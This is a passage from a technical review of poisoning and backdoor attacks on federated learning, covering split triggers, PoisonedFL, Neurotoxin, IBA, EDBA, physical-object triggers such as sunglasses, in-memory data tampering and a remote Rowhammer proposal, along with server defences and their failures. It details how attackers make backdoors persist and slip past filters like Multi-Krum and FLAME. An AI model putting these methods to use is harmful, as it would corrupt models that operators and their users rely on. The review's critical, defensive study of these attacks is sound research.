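Two of the exploratory tests are relevant to the earlier claims. In the first, Lian and colleagues repeated DBA's scaled-up attack on CIFAR10, with attackers submitting their updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. After 100 honest rounds, the split backdoor's ASR was 8.5 points higher than that of one attacker who had submitted once, which agrees with Xie and colleagues' result. But four attackers with the full trigger had an ASR 22.8 points higher than that single attacker's, and one attacker who submitted four times came within 6.1 points of that.

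DBA's advantage in this test therefore came from poisoning the model four times, which the attacker could have done without splitting the trigger. The attacker may still need several clients to do this if each client takes part only once, as phones do.

In the second test, 14 attackers used either the full trigger or FCBA's combinations of pieces. On CIFAR10, the combinations raised the ASR by 1.0 point at the end of the attack and by 9.1 points after 100 honest rounds. On clothing images, the gains were 0.2 and 1.9 points. Using 14 attackers instead of one had a much larger effect, 49 to 83 points. FCBA's overlapping pieces seem to help the backdoor last, since they gave a higher ASR in every repetition, but the ten extra clients could explain much of FCBA's original lead over DBA. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Lian and colleagues did not scale up the updates in this test, so the effects may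 differ in size in the original setup.

Partial overlap also made the backdoor last longer. When each of four clients trained on two neighbouring pieces of the trigger, the ASR on CIFAR10 after 100 honest rounds was 10 to 14 points higher than with one piece each. This was about as high as with the full trigger, though each poisoned image had half as many altered pixels.

### What a model learns from the pieces

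The heatmaps from 2020 suggested that the pieces worked as a trigger only in combination. Lian and colleagues tested this by measuring the ASR for every combination of the four pieces. In models that had trained on separate pieces, the most effective single piece had a median of 86% of the full trigger's ASR, compared with 19% in models that had trained on the full trigger.

In 19 of the 60 models that trained on pieces, a single piece had an ASR of at least 80%. A model counted as needing all four pieces if the full trigger reached 80% while every smaller combination stayed at or below 20%, and no model met this test. Splitting therefore seems to give the model several triggers that each partly work. This is partly compatible with the earlier results, since Xie and colleagues found that some pieces had a low ASR by themselves, and the median of 86% counts only the best of the four.

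This matters for testing defences, because a defence could stop the full trigger and leave a single piece working. Lian and colleagues looked at 15 papers that used DBA in their experiments, 11 on defences and 4 on attacks. None reported whether single pieces still worked.

### Do the pieces get past defences?

If pieces were harder to detect, a server that filters updates should accept more of them. Lian and colleagues found no sign of this on CIFAR10 with four attackers in each group:

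| Defence | ASR, full trigger | ASR, pieces | Malicious updates accepted, full trigger | Malicious updates accepted, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9% | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| FLAME | 28% | 9% | 22% | 17% |
| FLTrust | 21% | 7% | 64% | 58% |
| Norm clipping with noise | 71% | 61% | 100% | 100% |

The pieces did worse against all four defences. Clipping with noise does not reject updates, but the other three defences do, and they accepted slightly fewer of the pieces. These figures do not directly overturn the results from 2020, because Lian and colleagues did not test RFA or FoolsGold. But the earlier results did not include a comparison between equal numbers of attackers, so they cannot show that DBA got past RFA and FoolsGold because of the splitting.

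### Pieces in the corners of the image

DBA placed its four bars within a few pixels of each other. When Lian and colleagues moved them to the four corners of the image, splitting the trigger became an advantage. The table gives the difference in ASR, 100 rounds after the attack, between four attackers who each had one piece of the trigger and four who each had the full trigger.

| Data and network | Bars close together | Bars in the corners |
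|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet-18 | −9.6 points | +16.6 points |
| CIFAR10, VGG-11 | −16.5 points | +10.0 points |
| CIFAR10 in grayscale, ResNet-18 | −7.0 points | +18.5 points |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | −1.3 points | +2.6 points |

The corner arrangement favored the pieces in all five repetitions on each row, but even five out of five gives a p-value of 0.0625 on a two-sided sign test, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the first row, moving the bars raised the full trigger's ASR by only 2.3 points but the split trigger's by 28.5, so the corners are not simply a better place for any trigger.

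Xie and colleagues had found the opposite. Pieces in the corners had a low ASR on all three of their image datasets. They suggested that a convolutional network, which examines small areas of an image at a time, cannot recognise such distant pieces as one trigger. The network may not need to, if each piece works on its own. The attacks also differed, since Xie and colleagues used a few scaled-up updates and Lian and colleagues used many ordinary ones. No experiment has tested the corners under both conditions. Corner pieces also failed on Lian and colleagues' small convolutional networks for digits and clothing, where they ended the attack about 63 points behind the full trigger. That test used the short training that had hampered the pieces before, and Lian and colleagues did not repeat it with longer training.

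The arrangement of the bars also affected how well the backdoor survived a repair. Lian and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and retrains the model to ignore it, to models trained on CIFAR10. With the bars close together, the repair worked slightly better on the split backdoor, cutting its ASR from 86% to 12%, compared with 87% to 21% for the full trigger. With the bars in the corners, the split backdoor fell from 93% to 58% and the full trigger from 86% to 35%, so the split backdoor's lead in ASR grew from about seven points to 23. It kept a lead in all five repetitions, but the size varied from 13 to 48 points, and the repair used just 100 clean images and one group of settings. In the repaired corner models, the best single piece of the trigger had an average ASR of only 11%.

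## Attacks spread over many training rounds

In a gradual attack, the attacker shifts the global model slightly in each round, by an amount that looks like ordinary variation, and relies on the shifts adding up. Suppose an honest client's value for one parameter averages zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a malicious client adds a bias of 0.1 to its own value every round. Nobody could notice the bias in a single round, but over 400 rounds it adds up to 40. The random noise partly cancels, so its typical total is only $\sqrt{400} = 20$. The total bias and typical total noise are equal after 100 rounds, and after 10,000 rounds the bias is ten times as large.

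The same arithmetic can help the server. If it added up each client's values over 400 rounds, the malicious client's total would start to stand out. But the server would have to remember which client had sent what. (A related attack, covered in the next section, alters a device's training data in memory between passes over it.)

### Why the server has to remember

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proved that an aggregation rule cannot stop these attacks if shuffling the clients' names in every round does not change its result. The median, trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all have this property because they use only the current round's updates.

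A server that judges each round separately cannot always distinguish an attack from honest variation. Suppose that in each round it receives one value for a parameter from each of 100 clients, and that about ten of the values are 10 and the rest are 0. If all the clients are honest and each has a one-in-ten chance of sending a 10, the true average is 1. If the honest clients always send 0 and an attacker with 20 clients has about half of them send 10, the true average is 0. Any one round looks practically the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the current round must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one. In the second case, a server that kept records would soon detect that the 10s always came from the same 20 clients.

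The theorem says that for any such rule there is a training problem on which the final error is at least of the order

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\delta$ is the malicious share, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of honest gradients, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward. The number of rounds does not appear, so longer training does not help. The proof does need a few dozen malicious clients for a run of 1,000 rounds, and it concerns the worst problem for each rule, which may be harder than the one an operator actually has.

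### Momentum and centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy has two parts. The first is client momentum. Instead of its latest gradient $g_i$, each honest client sends a running average of its gradients:

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\, m_i$$

With $\beta = 0.99$, noise with a standard deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.07, while a constant bias of 0.1 stays at 0.1. Malicious clients can still send any values, but the honest values are now so close together that malicious ones are hard to hide among them.

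The second part is centred clipping, which limits how far each client can pull the result away from a starting point $v$, normally the previous round's result:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

With $v = 1.0$ and a limit $\tau$ of 0.5, the five updates from the earlier example (1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 100) differ from $v$ by 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and 99. The rule cuts the last difference to 0.5. The five differences then average 0.14, so the new value is 1.14. The average of the four honest updates is 1.05.

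Momentum also works with other rules, but Karimireddy and colleagues had a separate reason to avoid the median and Krum. They trained a digit classifier on data in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed a second, and so on. Even without attackers, the classifier trained with these rules learned only the two most common digits and stopped at 75% accuracy, because the rules treated gradients from the rarer digits as outliers.

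On CIFAR10 with 25 clients, five of them malicious, momentum generally improved every aggregation rule. Centred clipping with momentum did best in almost all the tests, and under the LIE attack it came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers. The proof for centred clipping covers a malicious share of only 10%, half the share in these tests.

These results apply only partly to networks of phones. The theory assumes that all clients draw their data from the same source and that the same clients stay malicious throughout. If the attacker can change which clients it controls from round to round, the lower bound applies to every method, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance to prevent this. That would suit a network of twenty hospitals, but a phone that takes part only once has no earlier gradients to average.

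### PoisonedFL

When an attacker pushes the model in a different direction each round, much of the effect cancels out. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured how many entries of a malicious update changed sign from one round to the next, using handwritten digits and a server that used the trimmed mean. Random signs would change half the time. Under Fang and colleagues' attack, about 10% changed during roughly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model performed badly. The share later rose above 40%, and the model recovered. Under MPAF, the share was always above 35%, even though MPAF pushes the model toward a fixed point, presumably because the push reverses whenever a parameter overshoots that point.

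Their own attack, PoisonedFL, uses fake clients that never change direction. Before it starts, the attacker picks a plus or minus sign at random for every parameter. All the fake clients keep this list of signs, $s$, for the whole of training, and in round $t$ they submit

$$\Delta^{m} = c_t\,\lVert w_t - w_{t-1}\rVert\,(v_t \odot s)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The direction has nothing to do with the task, but moving a model far enough in almost any random direction ruins it. The rest of the formula sets the size of the push. The attacker makes it proportional to the last change in the global model, and uses $v_t$, a list of relative sizes, to make some entries larger than others. To get $v_t$, it subtracts its own previous update, suitably rescaled, from the last global change and treats the remainder as an estimate of what honest clients sent.

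The factor $c_t$ starts at 8, and the attacker lowers it when the server seems to be rejecting the fake updates. To check this, the attacker counts how many of the global model's parameters moved in the direction it wanted over the last 50 rounds. If the server had rejected every fake update, about half would match by chance. If the count is not significantly above half (at a p-value of 0.01), the attacker multiplies $c_t$ by 0.7, but never lowers it below 0.5. With a million parameters, a match of 50.12% is already significant, so the attacker lowers $c_t$ only when the attack has almost no effect.

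The main PoisonedFL experiments had 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, so one sixth of all clients were malicious. The server selected 10% of clients in each round. The attack reduced the model to roughly random guessing or worse in 29 of 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation rule, with plain averaging counted as one of the rules. On CIFAR10, 5% as many fake clients as honest ones were enough to defeat every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

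Xie, Fang and Gong also designed defences against their own attack. One looks for clients whose updates hardly ever change sign. It caught the fake clients until they began flipping the signs of a random 8% or so of their entries and giving those entries tiny values. It then caught none of them, and the attack still worked. Another defence shrinks the total change in the model since training began. This reduced the error but left it high, because the change was still in the wrong direction. The result against the first defence somewhat overstates the attack's strength, since PoisonedFL is supposed to work without knowledge of the defence and the modified version was built to beat a known one.

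### The 2026 reruns

*XFED* ran PoisonedFL again and got very different results. The table shows the attack impact on handwritten digits in percentage points.

| Server's rule | Original tests | 2026 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 87.9 | 83.6 |
| Median | 81.8 | 8.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6 | 14.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 73.2 | 4.7 |
| FLTrust | 85.2 | 7.2 |
| FLAME | 85.7 | 3.6 |

On the other datasets, PoisonedFL did more damage to the coordinate-wise rules. On CIFAR10, its impact was 38 points against the median (compared with 26 for XFED) and 51 against the trimmed mean. But across the eight main tests in *XFED*, its impact never exceeded nine points against FLTrust, FLAME or FreqFed, or 12 against Clipped-Clustering. Against SignGuard, its impact was 38 and 41 points in two tests and less than nine in the rest.

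The settings differed in several ways. Most of the reruns used a few dozen to 100 clients, which held similar data and all took part in every round. Those choices alone probably don't explain the different results, because PoisonedFL remained effective when Xie, Fang and Gong varied both the similarity of the data and the share of clients selected. It also did little against those four defences when *XFED* simulated 50,000 clients with 1% selected per round. The length of training may matter more. The original digit experiment ran for roughly 2,500 rounds, while the rerun on CIFAR10 lasted 255. An attack that depends on accumulation should do better over ten times as many rounds, but nobody has tested this directly.

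In one of the original experiments, Xie, Fang and Gong replaced the adjustable size with a very large fixed one. The attack worked about as well as before against the median and trimmed mean, but much worse against Multi-Krum and other defences that reject whole updates. A constant direction is therefore enough against the coordinate-wise rules, but to succeed against the other defences the attack must also find a size that the server accepts. The reruns suggest that PoisonedFL's method of finding that size is unreliable. The rerun's figure for FLTrust is also less surprising than the original one, since a randomly chosen direction should have little in common with the update that the server computes from its root data.

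Both sets of results come from researchers with their own attack to promote, and neither set includes client momentum with centred clipping among the defences. Momentum should expose fake clients that push the model in the same direction for hundreds of rounds, at least where the server selects each client often enough.

### Why backdoors fade

A backdoor may have a high ASR while the attacker keeps submitting poisoned updates, but the model often continues training after the attacker leaves, and the backdoor may not last. Dao and colleagues' figures for edge-case attacks and A3FL, for example, come from rounds in which malicious clients were still attacking, so they do not show whether the backdoor would remain a month later. A dishonest hospital that takes part in every round can keep renewing its backdoor, but an attacker with only a few phones probably can't and needs one that persists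 without new poisoned updates.

Honest clients unintentionally weaken the backdoor as they train. Suppose the backdoor depends on raising one parameter from 0.2 to 0.9. If ordinary predictions also depend on that parameter, honest training will tend to move it back towards the value that works best for those predictions. If ordinary predictions barely depend on it, honest gradients for it will be small and it may stay near 0.9.

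*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) describes a backdoor attack that avoids the parameters honest training changes most. In a typical round, most of the change from honest training occurs in a small fraction of the parameters. The attacker subtracts one global model from the next to find which parameters changed most, then trains its backdoor without changing the top 1% or so. The attacker needs no access to anyone else's data or updates.

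They measured persistence by a backdoor's lifespan, which is the number of rounds it takes for the attack success rate (ASR) to fall below 50% after the attacker leaves. Their main test used a word-prediction model trained on Reddit posts, with 8,000 devices, and the backdoor made the model complete phrases about people's skin colour with insults. The server clipped oversized updates throughout, and the attacker controlled one device in each round it joined.

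| Reddit test | Lifespan, ordinary backdoor | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger | 78 rounds | 123 rounds |
| Two-word trigger | 54 rounds | 93 rounds |
| One-word trigger | 32 rounds | 122 rounds |
| Three-word trigger, 100 devices per round instead of 10 | 56 rounds | 154 rounds |

Neurotoxin's advantage was greatest for the one-word trigger, a common word that honest clients keep retraining because it appears in their posts. Avoiding more parameters helped only up to a point, because the backdoor becomes harder to learn without the most useful ones. Neurotoxin was also more sensitive than the ordinary backdoor to random noise added by the server, which disturbs the parameters that honest clients change little as much as those they change a lot. In one test, noise cut Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41, and the ordinary backdoor's from 17 to 13.

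These lifespans are comparatively long, but training on phones usually takes far more rounds. A backdoor that lasts 122 rounds would therefore reach users only if the attacker stopped near the end of training or the operator released a version of the model before the backdoor faded. An operator who could continue training with trusted devices for a few hundred rounds would probably remove most of the backdoors in the table.

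### Triggers that last

In *IBA*, short for "irreversible backdoor attack", Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues combine the choice of quiet parameters with a trigger that the attacker trains. A second neural network adds a different pattern to each image to push the model towards the target class. The pattern is fairly visible at first, and the attacker gradually makes it faint while training the backdoor into the model. To find the quiet parameters, the attacker keeps a running record of its own clean gradients from every round it has joined, whereas Neurotoxin uses only the last global change. The longer record should give a steadier estimate, but only if the server selects the attacker's client repeatedly.

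Nguyen and colleagues compared IBA run from one malicious client with DBA run from four. The table shows the ASR when the attackers left and 250 rounds later.

| Dataset | IBA | DBA |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% → 99.1% | 99.7% → 38.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 87.5% → 83.2% | 69.6% → 42.6% |

IBA persists far better than DBA, but the comparison cannot show why, because the two attacks differ in both their triggers and the parameters they alter, and DBA was not designed to last. The trigger may explain most of the difference. IBA trains its pattern until it fools an unpoisoned local model about 85% of the time, though the pattern at that stage is more visible than the final one. As with DPOT, some of the measured success may therefore not come from a planted backdoor that honest training could erase. Nguyen and colleagues report an ASR of about 10% on CIFAR10 without an attack, which is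 chance level, so that baseline presumably did not use a fully trained pattern. They also assume the attacker knows the server's defences.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, blame fading on the overlap between the backdoor task and the main task. A trigger that merely pushes an image across the boundary between "car" and "bird" depends on where that boundary lies, and honest training keeps moving it. Their attack, EDBA, instead looks for a trigger $T$ that makes the model's output on an image as unlike its normal output as possible:

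$$\min_T \; \cos\big(f(x+T),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of class scores the model gives image $x$, and the cosine is highest when two lists have the same pattern. The attacker then trains the model to give the target label to images with this trigger, penalizing it for moving far from the global model. For text, the attack replaces words with rare ones at the positions where a change affects the output most.

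In a test on CIFAR10 with FLAME as the defence, attackers took part for 400 rounds and then left. EDBA's success rate stayed high for more than 1,000 further rounds, while the rates for Neurotoxin and a plain fixed trigger gradually declined. Adding EDBA's trigger to Neurotoxin made it stronger and longer-lasting. This suggests that the trigger and the choice of parameters each contribute to the attack.

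The explanation is less well supported than the result. Wang, Wang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the two tasks use different parts of the model. Some of their baselines also look weak. In their main comparison, the plain fixed trigger reached an ASR of only 9% with no defence, whereas Zhang, Gong and Reiter got 100% from a fixed trigger on the same dataset, though in a different set-up. Testing EDBA's final trigger on a model trained only by honest clients would show how much of its 1,000-round persistence came from the poisoning.

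## Physical attacks on training

Researchers use "physical" for three very different attacks on training. One attacker may use a real object, such as sunglasses, as a backdoor's trigger. Another may tamper with training data in a computer's memory, and a third may aim sounds or printed patterns at clients' microphones and cameras so that the resulting updates disturb the server's memory. The evidence is strongest for objects as triggers, though much of it comes from ordinary training on one computer.

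### Objects as triggers

To use a pattern of pixels as a trigger, an attacker has to alter the image after the camera takes it and before the model receives it. Someone who can only stand in front of another company's camera can't do that, but they can wear an object, such as a scarf, as the trigger.

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran the first large test of such triggers in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They knew of two smaller tests. In one, a yellow sticky note on a stop sign fooled a model that had trained on a digital yellow square. The other used glasses and had mixed results. Wenger and colleagues took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven everyday objects, and used them to adapt three existing face-recognition networks. A quarter of the training images showed volunteers wearing the trigger object, and these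 images were all labeled as one target person. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on other photographs of people wearing the object.

| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
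| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

Only the earrings did badly, and their 85% ASR on DenseNet came with a fall in ordinary accuracy to 63%. The earrings failed more often because face-recognition networks rely mostly on the middle of the face, and earrings hang at its edge. When Wenger and colleagues used an image editor to move the earring to the centre of the face, the ASR on VGG16 rose to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses down to the neck, the ASR fell from 99% to 81%.

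Few attackers could poison a quarter of a training set. In a harder test, the model had to recognise 75 people, including the ten volunteers. The target was one of the other 65, whose photographs the attacker could not alter. Sunglasses still reached an ASR of 100% and the bandana 98%, but the dots fell to 85% and the tape to 68%. This test is closer to the situation of a few malicious clients who photograph only themselves. However, the poisoned photographs went directly into a shared training set, whereas a federated server would average the attackers' updates with honest ones.

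### Setting off the backdoor by accident

Common accessories such as hats and scarves can set off a physical backdoor by accident, whereas a corner patch is unlikely to appear by chance. Wenger and colleagues tested the backdoored models on photographs of volunteers wearing 26 accessories other than the triggers. More than half of the accessories set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands were among those that did so most often. An operator might soon notice a backdoor like this.

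The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The same accessories set it off 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. This was because three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs, which taught the models to tell glasses from the trigger. After Wenger and colleagues removed those three people and retrained the models, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time.

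The precision of an object trigger therefore depends partly on the clean data. A federated attacker cannot see honest clients' data, so it cannot be sure how often other people will activate its backdoor by accident. To make this less likely, it can add correctly labeled pictures of similar objects to its own data. Doing so greatly reduced false activations for the bandana but did not eliminate them.

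### Photographed or edited objects

Photographing many people with the same object takes a lot of work, and researchers have found two ways to avoid this. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) searches public image collections for objects that already appear alongside the things a model has to classify, so an attacker only has to change the labels. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) uses generative image editing to add the object, and claims to be the first to do so for physical backdoors.

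Editing an object into training images helps a physical attacker only if the real object also triggers the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues tested this by pasting sunglasses and a bandana, photographed against a blank background, onto clean pictures of faces. In models trained on these edited pictures, the backdoor worked about as well on people wearing the real objects as on the edited pictures. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for a driving model. Its edited training images were not realistic, but the backdoor had a high attack success rate on real photographs, including 100 of people holding a red balloon.

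However, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* that backdoors trained on a fixed trigger were far less effective when the trigger's position or appearance changed, as both do in front of a real camera. Sunglasses carry over better than a fixed patch, possibly because they vary with the angle of the head in the training images. None of these experiments used federated learning.

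### SABLE

Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, brought triggers of this kind to federated learning with an attack called SABLE. In the first of their two tasks, a model classified the hair of people in celebrity photographs as black, blond, brown or gray, and the attacker wanted it to classify the hair of anyone in sunglasses as black. In the second, the trigger was a small blue cap above a stop sign, and the attacker wanted the model to classify the sign as a different one.

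The researchers used an AI image editor called MGIE to add the sunglasses and caps to both training and test images, instead of photographing real ones. The editor worked from short written instructions, and the researchers discarded results with obvious flaws. The paper describes its triggers as physically realisable, which seems fair, since anyone can buy sunglasses, but it leaves tests with real objects to future work. The editor may also leave faint traces in the images, and a model could learn to respond to those as well as to the sunglasses. The celebrity photographs presumably include some people in real sunglasses, and testing the model on those would have been an easy check.

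Each malicious client keeps pairs of images that are the same except for the trigger. It trains on them with the objective

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_{\text{sep}}\big[\delta - \lVert \phi(x^c) - \phi(x^t)\rVert^2\big]_+ + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

The first term is the error on clean images with their true labels and triggered images with the target label. In the second, $\phi$ is the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final answer, $x^c$ is the clean image and $x^t$ is the matching image with the trigger. The brackets with a plus sign mean that negative values count as zero. If the margin $\delta$ is 5 and the squared distance between the two lists is 3, the penalty is 2, and it falls to zero once the squared distance reaches 5. Because the trigger is the only intended difference between the images, this trains the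 network to represent the trigger and ignore the face or background. The last term penalises differences between the client's model and the global one. The client also avoids changing the parameters that matter most for clean images, as in Neurotoxin.

The experiments had eight clients with non-IID data, two of them malicious, and all eight took part in every round. For comparison, Herath and colleagues had the malicious clients train on the same kind of mixed data without the extra terms. They call this a Bagdasaryan-style attack, but they set its scaling factor to 1, so it is closer to ordinary data poisoning than to model replacement. Each cell of the table gives the ASR for this simpler attack, followed by the ASR for SABLE. FilterFL is a defence that tries to extract the backdoor part of an update and exclude it.

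| Server's rule | Hair colour, ResNet-18 | Hair colour, VGG-16 | Traffic signs, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 77.2% / 81.3% | 91.6% / 91.7% | 96.6% / 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0% / 86.5% | 84.7% / 83.6% | 97.8% / 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1% / 84.5% | 79.1% / 94.5% | 63.4% / 98.4% |
| FLAME | 59.3% / 59.8% | 70.3% / 80.2% | 98.8% / 99.4% |
| FilterFL | 62.1% / 87.8% | 57.6% / 78.1% | 89.8% / 90.0% |

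SABLE's additions made little difference under plain averaging and the trimmed mean, where simple poisoning already worked. They helped most against Multi-Krum, though they also made the attack somewhat easier to notice. On the hair-colour task with ResNet-18, clean accuracy under Multi-Krum was 79.5%, compared with 87.5% when only the six honest clients trained. An operator who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the eight-point gap.

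It is less clear which part of SABLE gets past Multi-Krum. The paper partly attributes this to the penalty for moving away from the global model. But in a later study with the same objective, the researchers set the weight of that penalty, $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$, to one millionth, which would make the penalty almost irrelevant. They tested how the two weights affect SABLE only under the trimmed mean, and did not test the attack without its protection of important parameters.

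Herath and colleagues conclude that tests with corner patches substantially underestimate the threat from natural triggers. Their experiments don't show this directly, because both attacks they compared used natural triggers. The experiments do show that a malicious client with a better training objective can get such a trigger past Multi-Krum and FilterFL, at least when it controls a quarter of a small federation. In a separate test with ten clients, the ASR rose with the share of malicious clients and reached 100% at 40% under all three rules tested. The ASR figures come from the last ten rounds of training, while the attackers were still taking part, so they don't measure whether the backdoor persists after the attackers leave.

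### The colour of the trigger

*Color Matters* (2026), by the same three researchers, tests whether a trigger works better when its colour resembles the target class. They used MGIE to add black or white masks and sunglasses to the celebrity photographs. The attacker wanted the model to mistake black hair for blond or blond hair for black. Two of ten clients were malicious. The table gives the ASR for simple poisoning without a defence and for SABLE against Multi-Krum.

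| Object | Target class | Simple poisoning, black object | Simple poisoning, white object | SABLE, black object | SABLE, white object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Blond | 84.7% | 91.7% | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Mask | Black | 99.9% | 91.3% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Sunglasses | Blond | 87.9% | 94.1% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| Sunglasses | Black | 96.6% | 93.0% | 97.7% | 94.9% |

The colour closer to the target had the higher attack success rate (ASR) in all eight comparisons. The paper reports an advantage of about 3% to 7%, but the gaps in its results range from 2.8 to 14.3 points. The largest gap is the least reliable, because the ASR for the black mask in that test had a standard deviation of 35 points.

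A white mask may work better with the target "blond" because it makes the poisoning more effective, or because it makes any model slightly more likely to predict "blond". Herath and colleagues could have distinguished between these explanations by adding the masks and sunglasses to test images for a model trained only by honest clients, but they report no such test. The original SABLE experiments did not include one either, and they used black sunglasses with the target "black hair", the more favourable combination. Judging by the last row of the table, white sunglasses would have lowered the ASR in those experiments by only a few points.

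Colour matters less here than position did for Wenger and colleagues' earrings. But an attacker can choose a matching colour with no extra effort, and a defence that does well against one colour may do somewhat worse against another.

### Altering data in memory

Most training programs go through their data several times, in passes called epochs, and keep the examples in memory between passes. Engineers often check a dataset before training but rarely look at this working copy. *An Incremental Gray-box Physical Adversarial Attack on Neural Network Training* (Al-qudah, Aloqaily and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that alters the copy in memory.

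After an epoch, the attacker randomly selects some of the images in memory, between 5% and 20% in the experiments. It either pastes a patch from a picture of a human eye over part of each image or replaces the whole image with another from the training set, leaving the labels unchanged. The attacker can do this only after the first epoch, or after every epoch with a new random selection each time. The attack is gray-box because the attacker can access the training data but does not need to know the network's architecture, parameters or gradients. "Physical" in the title refers to patches that depict real things, although software pastes them in.

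The damage accumulates because altered images stay altered. If the attacker alters a share $\alpha$ of the images each time, the share altered at least once after $r$ rounds is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^r$$

Ten epochs of training have nine gaps between them. With $\alpha$ at 10%, about 61% of the images have changed by the last epoch ($1 - 0.9^9$). The share is 37% with $\alpha$ at 5% and 87% with $\alpha$ at 20%. The network trains on mostly clean data early on, so with $\alpha$ at 10% the average share of changed images over all ten epochs is about 35%.

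Al-qudah and colleagues tested the attack on three iris-recognition networks, using 37,912 images of 48 people's eyes. The table gives the largest drop in the model's average confidence in its answers and the average drop in its F-score, a measure of how accurately it identified people.

| Network | Largest drop in confidence | Average drop in F-score |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 15.37% | 1.2% |
| VGG | 14.68% | 1.9% |
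| Xception | 24.88% | 1.5% |

The 24.88% drop came from fully replacing 20% of the images after every epoch. Replacing them only once cut confidence by about 5%.

The harm to accuracy was small considering how many images the attacker changed, probably because the wrong labels were spread across many people. When the attacker replaces a whole image and keeps the label, the new picture usually has someone else's name. If 87% of the images are replaced, each with a separately chosen random image, about 15% of the pictures of any one person still carry the right name, and about 2% carry each of the other 47 names. The right name is still by far the most common, so the network can learn it, but with less confidence. This could matter for a door lock that opens only above a set confidence level, because it might start to refuse authorised people.

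Al-qudah and colleagues call the attack stealthy because the F-score barely changed and training took at most 63 seconds longer. But they report that the loss rose on average during training when the attacker altered 10% or more of the images after every epoch. They present this rise as evidence that the attack works, but it is also one of the first things an engineer would notice.

The experiment did not use federated learning, and the attack would not suit it well. Clients often make only one pass over their data per round, as they did in the SABLE experiments, which leaves no gap between epochs. The alterations would build up only if the client's program kept the same copy of the data in memory between rounds. Even then, the server would average the resulting update with those from unaffected clients. Access to memory is also a strong assumption. An attacker who can rewrite a program's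 training images while it runs can probably rewrite the update it is about to send, and such model poisoning does more damage.

### Disturbing the server's memory through clients' sensors

A computer's main memory stores each bit as an electrical charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program makes the memory open the same row often enough, interference can drain charge from cells in neighbouring rows and turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. Security researchers call this Rowhammer. The memory normally restores each cell's charge about every 64 milliseconds, so the disturbance has to build up within that time. Rowhammer attackers usually need to run software on the victim's machine or have some other access to it.

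In *Remote Rowhammer Attack using Adversarial Observations on Federated Learning Clients* (2025, revised 2026), Yuan, Hao and colleagues propose a Rowhammer attack on the server that works from a distance. The attacker plays faint noise near clients' microphones or puts printed patterns in front of their cameras, and the clients train on what they record. The attacker designs the disturbance so that the clients' updates keep changing the same few parameters, which makes the server write repeatedly to the same part of its memory. In principle, the attacker needs only access to the places where the clients record, and does not need an account, a compromised device or any knowledge of the model.

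The proposed attack depends on how the operator has set up the server. Clients must send only their largest changes, which were 0.05% or 0.1% of all parameters in these tests. The server must keep the model in large continuous blocks at a fixed place in its memory. The network must also deliver updates directly into the server's memory, bypassing the processor, through remote direct memory access (RDMA). These settings make training faster, and data centres use RDMA widely. But the clients with microphones and cameras in public places or homes are mostly phones and smart speakers, which do not normally connect to a server through RDMA. Basic secure aggregation would also hinder the attack, because its masks cover every entry of an update, not just the few large changes.

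Yuan and colleagues simulated 20 to 50 clients that trained speech recognisers or an image classifier. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a program that generated the disturbances, and measured how often clients changed the same parameters in consecutive rounds. If clients change 1,000 parameters in one round and 700 of those again in the next, the repeated update rate is 70%. The program's disturbances produced rates of 63% to 76% when clients sent 0.1% of their changes, and 54% to 61% when they sent 0.05%. The results include no rates for undisturbed clients for comparison. Some repetition would happen anyway, because honest training tends to concentrate its largest changes in a small fraction of the parameters, which Neurotoxin exploits.

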